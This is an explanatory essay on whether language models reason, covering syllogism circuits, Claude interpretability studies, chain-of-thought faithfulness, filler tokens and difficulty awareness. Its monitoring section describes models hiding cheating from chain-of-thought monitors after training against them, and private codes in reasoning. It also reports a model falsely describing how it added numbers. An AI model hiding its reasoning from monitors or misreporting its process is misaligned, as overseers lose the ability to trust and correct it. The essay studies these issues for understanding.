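The results were less consistent when the arguments used words instead of letters. The circuit still accounted for most of the model's performance on "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", where the premises are true. On "All pilots are people. All people are blond", whose second premise is false, it was still necessary but no longer sufficient. In another test the researchers changed only the subject, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" or "people". The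 change had almost no effect on average with letters, but with words it weakened the preference for the right answer, by very different amounts in different examples. Kim and colleagues infer that other heads bring in what the model has learned about pilots and people, and that this interferes with the circuit. If they are right, a content effect can arise when world knowledge interferes with a general procedure in the same network.

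GPT-2 Medium is a weak reasoner, though. It preferred the right answer for only 67% of syllogisms of this form and 4% of those of another valid form. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model scored above 60%, but not for most of the others, which is evidence against a general grasp of logic. Slightly newer models did better. Llama 3.2, with a billion weights, got every syllogism with letters right but only 70% of those with false premises, while the best version of Qwen 2.5 tested got 100% and 90%. Even these models are very small by current standards.

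### Recall, rhyme and addition in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model from Anthropic. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea, and traced how some features caused others.

In one test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin, although the question doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model therefore appears to have found the state first and then the capital. It could have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin if the two often appeared together in its training text, but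 that link would not have produced Sacramento.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhymed verse, it identified possible rhyming words before it began a line, and those words influenced how it wrote the rest of the line. So a model that emits one token at a time can prepare for a token several words ahead, rather than looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

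For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel processes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. *How a LLM Thinks*, a summary of the research, lists this mismatch under "lack of meta-cognition". People usually describe the school method when they explain a sum in writing, so the model could have learned the explanation separately from the skill. The model still did the calculation, but its false account means that asking a chatbot how it reached an answer is a poor way to find out. This example doesn't settle whether models can ever observe their own states.

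### Many local rules

An experiment like the one with Texas shows that the model uses an intermediate state, but not how the model arrived at it, as later work on Othello-GPT makes clear. In 2023 researchers trained this transformer only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers could still use probes to read the position of the discs from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations to represent a flipped disc, the network predicted a next move that was legal on the altered board.

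Two studies in 2024 found that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", although it had seemed to have worked out the game and to be tracking the board by its rules. The network has a large number of local rules, some of which conflict, and it combines them into a prediction that is usually right. One such rule might be that a certain neighbouring square is probably black after a certain move. There is also no evidence that the network plays out possible future moves to choose the best one.

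This weakens the case for general reasoning more than the case for intermediate steps. Othello-GPT does represent the board, and its moves depend on that representation. But a collection of local rules can be accurate in typical games and fail in unusual ones, where the actual rule for flipping discs would still work. Haiku's step from Dallas to Texas could also depend on local rules like these, and a successful swap at the second step doesn't rule that out.

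### The J-space

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published a broader search for intermediate steps, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The paper draws on global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel, and information becomes available for deliberate reasoning and speech when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of those processes can read. The team asked whether Claude has anything that plays a similar part, and looked for it among representations that the model could put into words.

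The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what a small change in the activations at one layer would do to the model's later output. For a layer ℓ, it computes the matrix

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations for token t at that layer and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average runs over positions in a thousand texts. On any single text, the effect of a change would depend heavily on what that text happened to be about. The average picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, whether now or later. Applying the matrix to a set of activations, and then converting the result to token scores in the usual way, gives a ranked list of words.

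Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. In the first third of the layers, the lens shows little of interest, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token. In between, it often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

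Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, the same order in which a person would calculate them.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these words by swapping them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally continues with 8, and the lens shows "spider". When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also repeated the rhyming experiment. Sonnet 4.5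 was going to end a line with "the coming fight", but after they replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also changed the word before it.

Swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the swap doesn't work just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". In a second check, the researchers used probes to find each intermediate idea without the lens, then split what the probe found into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the large part changed it in 28%. When they also held the J-space fixed, swapping the large part changed the answer in only 6% of cases. Two-step recall therefore seems to depend mostly on the small part.

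Other swaps tested whether different operations can use the same representation. For example, when the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across all categories, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens looks for them in the wrong place.

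Much of what the model does doesn't require the J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token. Performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements barely declined, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they did this across a wide range of layers. Performance on mathematics problems declined less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

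Removing Claude's J-space caused large losses on several tasks, including translation and summarising, but the researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it. Anthropic therefore overstates the result when it writes, in a summary for general readers, that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

The team doesn't claim that Claude has the full architecture of a global workspace like the one proposed for the brain, since a forward pass has no feedback loops and they found no clearly separate specialised processors. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. The lens is only approximate. It can identify only ideas that have a single-token name, some of its readouts make no sense, and it lists ideas without showing how they fit together. The team hasn't found out how ideas get into the J-space.

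Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside scrutiny is important. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers during the study, which changed partly in response. Their comments improved the work but are not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an outside guide to the method, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the study shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

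### Which standards of reasoning the results meet

None of this shows that the model meets Boghossian's Taking Condition. Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that one internal state causes another, but in Boghossian's example of the depressive, one thought causes another without any inference. An experiment would have to show that the model takes the first state to support the second, and it is unclear what such an experiment would look like.

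It is harder to say whether networks make the bare inferential transitions that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. Wu's network comes closest, because it represents letters and values separately and follows the links between them whatever they are. Millière and Buckner still leave open whether its representations have the required sentence-like structure and whether its method counts as a built-in logical rule. The case is weaker for chatbots. A model may have combined "spider", "legs" and "eight" into something like "spiders have eight legs", but a J-lens readout containing those words doesn't show whether it has.

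Millière and Buckner use Shea's distinction to count Wu's network as a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content. GPT-2's syllogism circuit qualifies in part, since it works with arbitrary letters but fails when the words bring in conflicting knowledge. Two-step recall in Claude depends partly on content. Getting from Texas to Austin requires a particular fact about Texas, but the model can also apply the same operation to different countries, or different operations to the same country, which is more general than a stored association.

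Buckner's standard is the easiest to meet because it requires only procedures that respond to structure and carry over to new cases. It's reasonable to say that these models meet it. Wu's network handled programs it had never seen, and Claude combined separate facts through an intermediate step that the question didn't name. Othello-GPT's patchwork of local rules doesn't count against this, because the standard doesn't require a complete theory of the subject, just as a lioness doesn't need a complete theory of sand to hunt giraffes.

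## Whether the written chain of thought is the thought process

When a reasoning model is asked whether 91 is prime, it may write "7 × 13 = 91" before it answers "No". Calling this text the model's thinking combines three claims. The first is that writing the text makes a right answer more likely. The second is that the text helps because of what it means, so a row of dots in its place would not have the same effect. The third is that the text describes what produced the answer. This third claim would be false if the model was already going to answer "No" because its training text often mentions 91 as a number that only looks prime, and it wrote out the factors just because people usually do.

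Hardly anyone disputes that a written chain of thought improves answers. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that this is clear, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model and that much of it can be cut. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could have produced it, unlike Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59, which came after the sum.

### Why writing steps down helps

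Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 5, then to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 3. A model that writes "5, 1, 1, 3" needs only two facts for each number, the ball's previous position and the next swap. With a thousand swaps, it would have to write a thousand numbers, but the last would be no harder to work out than the first.

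A model that answers immediately has to process all the swaps in one forward pass. One layer could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next could combine the pairs into fours, and ten such layers would cover about a thousand swaps. But the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails if the list is long enough.

Complexity theorists have good reason to think that no cleverer method exists. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the earlier result that transformers which answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds of parallel operations, however long the input. Following the ball is a problem that a finite automaton can solve. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states.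 Most theorists believe that TC⁰ does not include every problem these machines can solve, though nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal then show that how much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the number of input tokens, n. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of n, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, including the one for the cups. If it grows as a polynomial, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They prove that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. With no limit on the length of the chain, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*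 (2026).

These proofs show that suitable weights exist for idealised transformers, but not that training will produce them. However, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments in which a chain of thought greatly raised accuracy on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements, as in the cups problem, and repeatedly squaring a number. The gain was largest for networks with few layers.

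So on long tasks of this kind, the tokens have to carry information about the intermediate steps, and a row of identical dots would not be enough. But people needn't be able to read that information. A model that consistently wrote "moon" for position 5 and "cat" for position 1 would find the ball just as well. The theory supports the claim that the tokens' content matters, but it doesn't show that the tokens mean what a reader would take them to mean.

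### Dots instead of words

Even a row of dots can help a model with tasks that can be split into independent parts. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small transformer, with 34 million weights and four layers, to say whether a list of numbers contains three that cancel out. For example, 12, 34 and 64 cancel out because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. When the transformer had to answer immediately, it did badly on the longer lists, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it reached 100% accuracy.

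The dots give the network extra places to compute. The activations at one dot can hold the sum of one pair of numbers, and the next layer can check whether some third number cancels that sum. The network can check all the pairs at the same time, then use the final token to find a dot where the check succeeded. It can't track the ball under the cups in parallel like this, because each position of the ball depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

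The network learned to use dots only after training on chains of thought that split the task into independent parts. It didn't learn this from chains in which one step depended on another, as is the case in most human reasoning. The commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on standard tests when given dots.

Larger models do gain some accuracy from filler text, without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", dots or a sequence like "1 2 3 4 5" raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, they raised it from 31% to 61%. When the model had to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to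 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also examined the model's activations at the dots. On the questions with two facts, they could read the first number from the activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, they could usually still read both numbers but not the sum. On questions like the one about Mozart, they copied the activations at the dots from one question into the model's run on another. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer generally became much more likely.

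A model computes differently with written steps than with a row of dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in the activations right before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in much the same order as when the model answers at once, but spread over more positions. The experiments with dots therefore show only that a model can do a limited amount of work that doesn't appear in its text.

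### Training on the wrong traces

Kambhampati's group has produced the best-known evidence against the claim that meaning is what helps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a standard search algorithm called A* solves them, and a program can check each step. A* keeps a list of cells it might explore, and always takes next the one with the lowest value of

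f = g + h,

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The researchers had A* print every step, and used this record as the chain of thought in the training examples.

A network trained only on mazes and paths solved 10% of new mazes of the same type, while one also trained on the A* records solved 79.9%. The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The network trained on these solved 83.3%, although none of the records it wrote was a valid search of the maze it was given. In a second version of the experiment, with cave-like mazes, the network trained on shuffled records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct records.

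This shows that a chain of thought can raise accuracy a great deal even if its content is unrelated to the problem, but not that a network trained on correct records ignores them. During training, the network given shuffled records could learn to ignore their content and benefit from the extra tokens in some other way. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of correct and shuffled records, and a moderate share of shuffled records led to lower accuracy than training on only one kind. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. But we would also expect accuracy to drop if networks use the content of the records when it is reliable, and get wrong answers from it when it isn't.

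The results for the network trained only on correct records are stronger evidence that the paths did not depend on the records. Of its correct paths, 87.9% came with a valid record on mazes that needed searches as long as those in its training, 61.7% on mazes that needed somewhat longer searches, and 51.8% on mazes that needed the longest. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, raised accuracy on the cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One illegal step makes a whole record invalid, and a record with a single error could still have guided the path. But a network that depended on its records would probably not improve so much while the records got worse.

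These networks had about 380 million weights and were trained only on mazes. The researchers got broadly similar results when they trained an existing model with eight billion weights, which is still small. It is unknown whether the same holds for a commercial reasoning model.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue from results like these that people should stop calling such text "thinking". They suggest that a chain of thought is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

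P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T),

and training teaches the model to write such text for itself. Nothing in this requires A to make sense to a person. They don't deny that it sometimes does, but think this may be an accident of training on human writing.

One of the arguments from Kambhampati and colleagues is weaker. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model broke off and reconsidered its approach. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" when something has changed in their mind, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token. But something in the activations made "aha" likely at that point and not earlier. It could have been a detected error or a habit of writing "aha" after a certain amount of text. The J-space experiments suggest that researchers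 could find out which.

Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not the text before it makes sense, so it does little to make chains of thought easy for people to follow. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training encourages faithful chains. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, its developers then trained it to write readable English, and its accuracy fell.

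### Which steps change the answer

Chains of thought are not shuffled in ordinary use, so researchers have also tested whether models depend on the text they write for themselves. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early attempt, altered a model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. Later studies do this for single steps.

The figure that Quanta Magazine quotes, that 30 to 60% of the steps have minimal effect, comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a paper since updated with newer models. They change the numbers in one step slightly, make the model answer right after that step, and measure how much the probability of its original answer falls. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

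score = ½(|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|).

In an invented example, altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.16. The step adds little when the earlier steps are intact, because they have already led the model to the answer, but it makes the answer much more likely when they are not.

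Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. These are open models, but they are recent and some are very large, so these results are more relevant to commercial systems than the maze results are.

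The method probably exaggerates how many steps are decorative, though. Since the model has to answer right after the step, a step that matters only through later ones will score close to zero. For example, after the first line of a long calculation, the model can't yet give the final answer whether that line is right or wrong, so altering it changes nothing. This would explain why intermediate calculations made up most of the decorative steps, and why later steps scored higher on average.

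Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. So the model could answer without a lot of the text in the finished chains. But the remaining steps may include results that the model needed the deleted steps to reach.

To avoid this problem, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. To check that these differences weren't due to the kind of error, they also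 made the same kind, a changed number, in both easy and hard arithmetic. The share of wrong answers was 3.9% on the easy problems and 64.5% on the hard ones.

A model seems to depend on its chain of thought more when it finds the task harder, which fits the theory. If it can do the sum in one forward pass, it doesn't need the written steps, and a mistake in them does no harm. A second small model behaved the same way. In a third, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, errors spread less often on all tasks.

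A model that recovers from a planted error isn't necessarily ignoring its text, because a careful reasoner would notice the mistake and correct it. Jia and Mu used another language model to separate corrections from cases where the model carried on as if the error weren't there, but the results varied widely. Depending on the judge's instructions, it labeled from 4% to 89% of the recoveries as carrying on. Two human readers agreed most with the version that labeled few recoveries as corrections. The finding that errors do more damage on hard tasks doesn't depend on this distinction.

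### Influences that the chain leaves out

A model might use every step it writes and still leave out something that affected its answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. They keep only the cases where the model switches to C and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. In a study Anthropic published the same year, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models in many settings mentioned the hints they had used less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some, according to a summary by Brauer and colleagues. The rate evidently depends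 on the model and the hint, so there is no single figure for how faithful chains of thought are.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small open models, argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint may have led the model to consider C first, and the model may then have found a good argument for C and written it down. In that case the argument did help to produce the answer, and the chain is incomplete but not false. A reader can still check the argument, but can't tell from the chain whether the model would have said C without the professor's remark.

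The hint experiments show that a chain of thought doesn't always include everything that produced the answer, but they don't show whether what it does include is true.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, raised a different doubt, about whether models that write long chains of thought can carry out a procedure reliably. Shojaee and colleagues gave models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers past one another, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying a group across a river.

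"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same family, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models reached that point later. As they approached it, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though the puzzles were getting harder and they had tokens to spare. Many readers interpreted this as giving up.

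The reply *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes three objections. One is that some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model would score zero on them however well it reasoned. This is a clear flaw in those puzzles, but it can't explain the results on the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

Another objection is that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to produce a very long answer. The Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. At ten tokens a move, listing the moves would take more than 300,000 tokens, and a model that stopped early might only have reached its output limit. On this reading, the drop in effort was a response to that limit. But ten discs take as few as 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so the limit can explain failures only on the larger towers.

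The remaining objection is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, whereas a river-crossing puzzle can have a short solution and still require a lot of search.

The all-or-nothing scoring also makes the collapse look more dramatic than it may have been. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete a tower of seven discs, which takes 127 moves, in about 28% of attempts, but a tower of ten discs in only about 0.003%. At 99.9% per move, it would still complete ten discs about 36% of the time. We would therefore expect a sudden fall to zero from a system that follows the right procedure with occasional slips, as well as from one that has no procedure. The fall does show that the models were not executing the procedure reliably, which any cheap computer can do.

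Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how developers had trained the models Apple tested, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may well be right about newer models, but he works for the company that sells them, and he cited no repeat of the experiment, saying only that one would be interesting. Kambhampati thinks Apple found the limit on how many steps those models had been trained to follow. He grants that this limit is higher in newer models, though unevenly, but thinks that most of the time they still haven't learned the algorithm.

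If Bubeck is right, the paper's results no longer show what current models can do. They also have less to do with the three claims about chains of thought than the paper's title suggests. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, so the written reasoning helped. And a model can fail on a long task even when it uses every word it has written.

### Reading the chain to monitor the model

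Developers have a practical reason to care whether chains of thought mean anything, because a model that plans to cheat on a task or deceive its user may write out the plan before acting on it. Researchers who hope to catch such plans usually want monitorability, which is less demanding than complete faithfulness. A chain is monitorable if a reader can tell from it whether the model is doing what the researchers are worried about. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out important factors.

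The example of the cups provides the best argument for monitoring. If a task is too long for one forward pass, the model has to write its intermediate results in the text, where someone can look for them. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help. Elaborate misbehaviour would presumably require planning that is too long for one forward pass. A model could in principle use a private code, like "moon" for position 5, but it would first have to learn one, and its training on human text favours ordinary language.

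Training can remove this advantage. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, a model trained hard against a monitor that reads its chain of thought may learn to write chains that the monitor accepts while it continues to cheat. In the same year, Korbak and colleagues called for developers to preserve the ability to monitor chains of thought, which they regard as fragile. Kambhampati and colleagues find this appeal ironic, since researchers would hardly need to make it if the chains were naturally readable.

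Jia and Mu are also pessimistic about monitoring the chain. They argue that it is uninformative on easy tasks, because the model doesn't depend on it, and that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can step in. Their point about easy tasks is sound, but the one about hard tasks is less convincing, because a monitor can read the whole chain before the model's answer or action takes effect, and the chain is worth reading precisely when the model depends on it. Their experiments also studied planted errors in three small models, not misbehaviour.

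Ordinary users can't do this monitoring themselves because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the raw chains of thought of their commercial models. Users see at most a summary. This is also why most independent experiments use open models. Seeing such text may even do harm. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a model's answers to questions they couldn't check. Those who also saw its chain of thought, or a summary of it, trusted the answers more, whether or not the answers were correct.

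The experiments with dots suggest another way to monitor a model, for those with access to its activations. Brauer and colleagues built a program that lists the words and numbers most strongly present at the dots, then uses a language model to pick out the likely intermediate results. The program recovered 82 to 94% of the intermediate results without being told the right values. But the tasks were simple and had clear intermediate values, which a plan to deceive someone may not have.

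## What it means to know that a question is hard

In Problem 6 of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, contestants had to prove that if a and b are positive whole numbers and ab + 1 divides a² + b² exactly, the result is a perfect square. For example, if a = 2 and b = 8, then 68 divided by 17 is 4, which is 2². Only eleven of the 268 contestants solved the problem completely, and it is still famous for its difficulty. A chatbot given it today may well begin its reply with "This is a notoriously difficult problem."

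A chatbot could correctly write that a problem is hard just because that statement appears on many web pages. A pupil who reads the problem for a minute and realises she will struggle knows something more, and she would know it even if she had never heard of the problem before.

### Hard for whom?

How hard a question is depends on who is answering it. Human difficulty is how hard a question is for people, which researchers estimate from the results of many test takers. Model difficulty is how often a given model fails the question under given settings, such as a limit on the length of its chain of thought. Suppose a large model proves the result in the 1988 contest problem in 97 of 100 attempts and a small one in 20 (all figures for this problem are invented, apart from the contest results). The large model may do so well because its training text contained the proof many times. If it calls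 the problem notoriously difficult, that is true for the 1988 contestants but not for the model itself. Conversely, counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is easy for people but was hard for language models.

A teacher choosing homework needs the human difficulty, while a user deciding whether to trust the proof needs the model difficulty. The two probably match for most questions, so a test of ordinary questions can't show which one a model is tracking. Researchers need questions like Problem 6 and "strawberry", where the two differ, to find out.

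### Five claims in one sentence

When people say that the small model, which fails four times out of five, "knows the problem is hard", they could be making any of these claims:

1. The model's activations carry information about how likely it is to fail.
2. That information changes how the model works on the problem, for example by making it write more steps or check its proof.
3. The model states the difficulty accurately, for example by giving itself a 20% chance.
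4. Its statement depends on its own internal state, and not only on wording that anyone could read.
5. The model represents that state as its own.

Researchers can test whether the activations carry information about difficulty by recording them just before the model starts to answer and training a probe on other questions to predict failure. If the probe gives an 80% chance of failure for Problem 6, and predicts about as well on hundreds of other new questions, the activations carry that information. The model may still not use it. If the model keeps writing the same sort of proof at the same length when researchers steer the activations towards "easy" or "hard", the information probably has no effect on its work.

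A model could also work differently on hard problems but describe their difficulty wrongly. It might write three times as many steps for Problem 6 as for a school exercise, and then tell the user that the problem was simple. Post-training could cause this if the people who rated its answers preferred confident ones.

A model's accurate estimate of its chance of success is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because an outsider might make the same estimate. Suppose the small model estimates that it has a 20% chance of solving Problem 6, and its estimates match its results on other questions. Someone who had never examined its activations might also say 20%, based on the word "Olympiad" and a general idea of what small models can do. A model has privileged access if it can learn about its own states in a way that an outsider with the same text can't. To show this, researchers have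 to compare the model's predictions with an outsider's, or change its internal state while keeping the text the same.

A model's report can depend on an internal state without representing that state as the model's own. A car's fuel light depends on the level in its tank, which a passenger can't see, but the car doesn't represent itself as low on fuel. To represent a state as its own, a model would need a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system. The word "I" in "I find this hard" is poor evidence of one, because the model learned from human writing, where such sentences are common. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that coherent, self-referring text creates, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

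The claims are partly connected. A model's words come from its activations, so if it reliably gives itself a lower chance of success on the problems it fails, its activations must contain information about difficulty by the time it writes the number. But that information may not have been there earlier, when the model chose its approach.

### When an internal state is about difficulty

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something, but Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires the state to reliably carry information about the thing, and the use condition requires that information to guide what the system goes on to do. Researchers can test the first condition with probes and the second with steering, as in the experiments on singular and plural subjects.

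A representation must also be able to be wrong. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees occasionally trigger it too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Most theories therefore appeal to the state's function, and say that it represents flies if evolution selected it for detecting flies. In a language model, training can take the place of evolution.

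Suppose a state inside a model is strong for olympiad problems and also for long, easy questions. It could represent difficulty unreliably or length accurately. If reinforcement learning strengthened the state because it led the model to write more steps where more steps earned a reward, its function is arguably to track difficulty, and a strong response to a long, easy question is an error. If pretraining produced the state because long questions tend to have long answers, it represents length. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which history is correct.

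Once researchers have a theory of what the state is for, they can test for errors. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and changing them to "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. Researchers could run a similar test if the small model quickly writes a wrong proof of Problem 6. If the probe reads "easy", and shifting the activations towards "hard" makes the model work more carefully, they would have some reason to say that the model had misjudged the problem.

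Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Philosophy of AI, 2026) that a probe may compute information that the network itself does not represent. They imagine that the activations of Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, contain only a record of the moves so far. A probe that had learned the rules during its own training could still compute where every disc was, although the network did not represent the board. Similarly, a probe could estimate a question's difficulty from activations that merely contained the question's words. This is one reason researchers usually keep probes simple.

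### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Beliefs have to combine with desires to produce action. If a pupil believes that Problem 6 is hard and wants a good mark, she will leave extra time for it or do the other problems first. If her supposed belief had no such effects, it would be odd to call it a belief.

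Goldstein and Levinstein consider two views of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has them if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that it also needs internal states with the right content and causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to tell whether a model has beliefs and desires on the representationalist view, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have less evidence about its behaviour than they have about people's.

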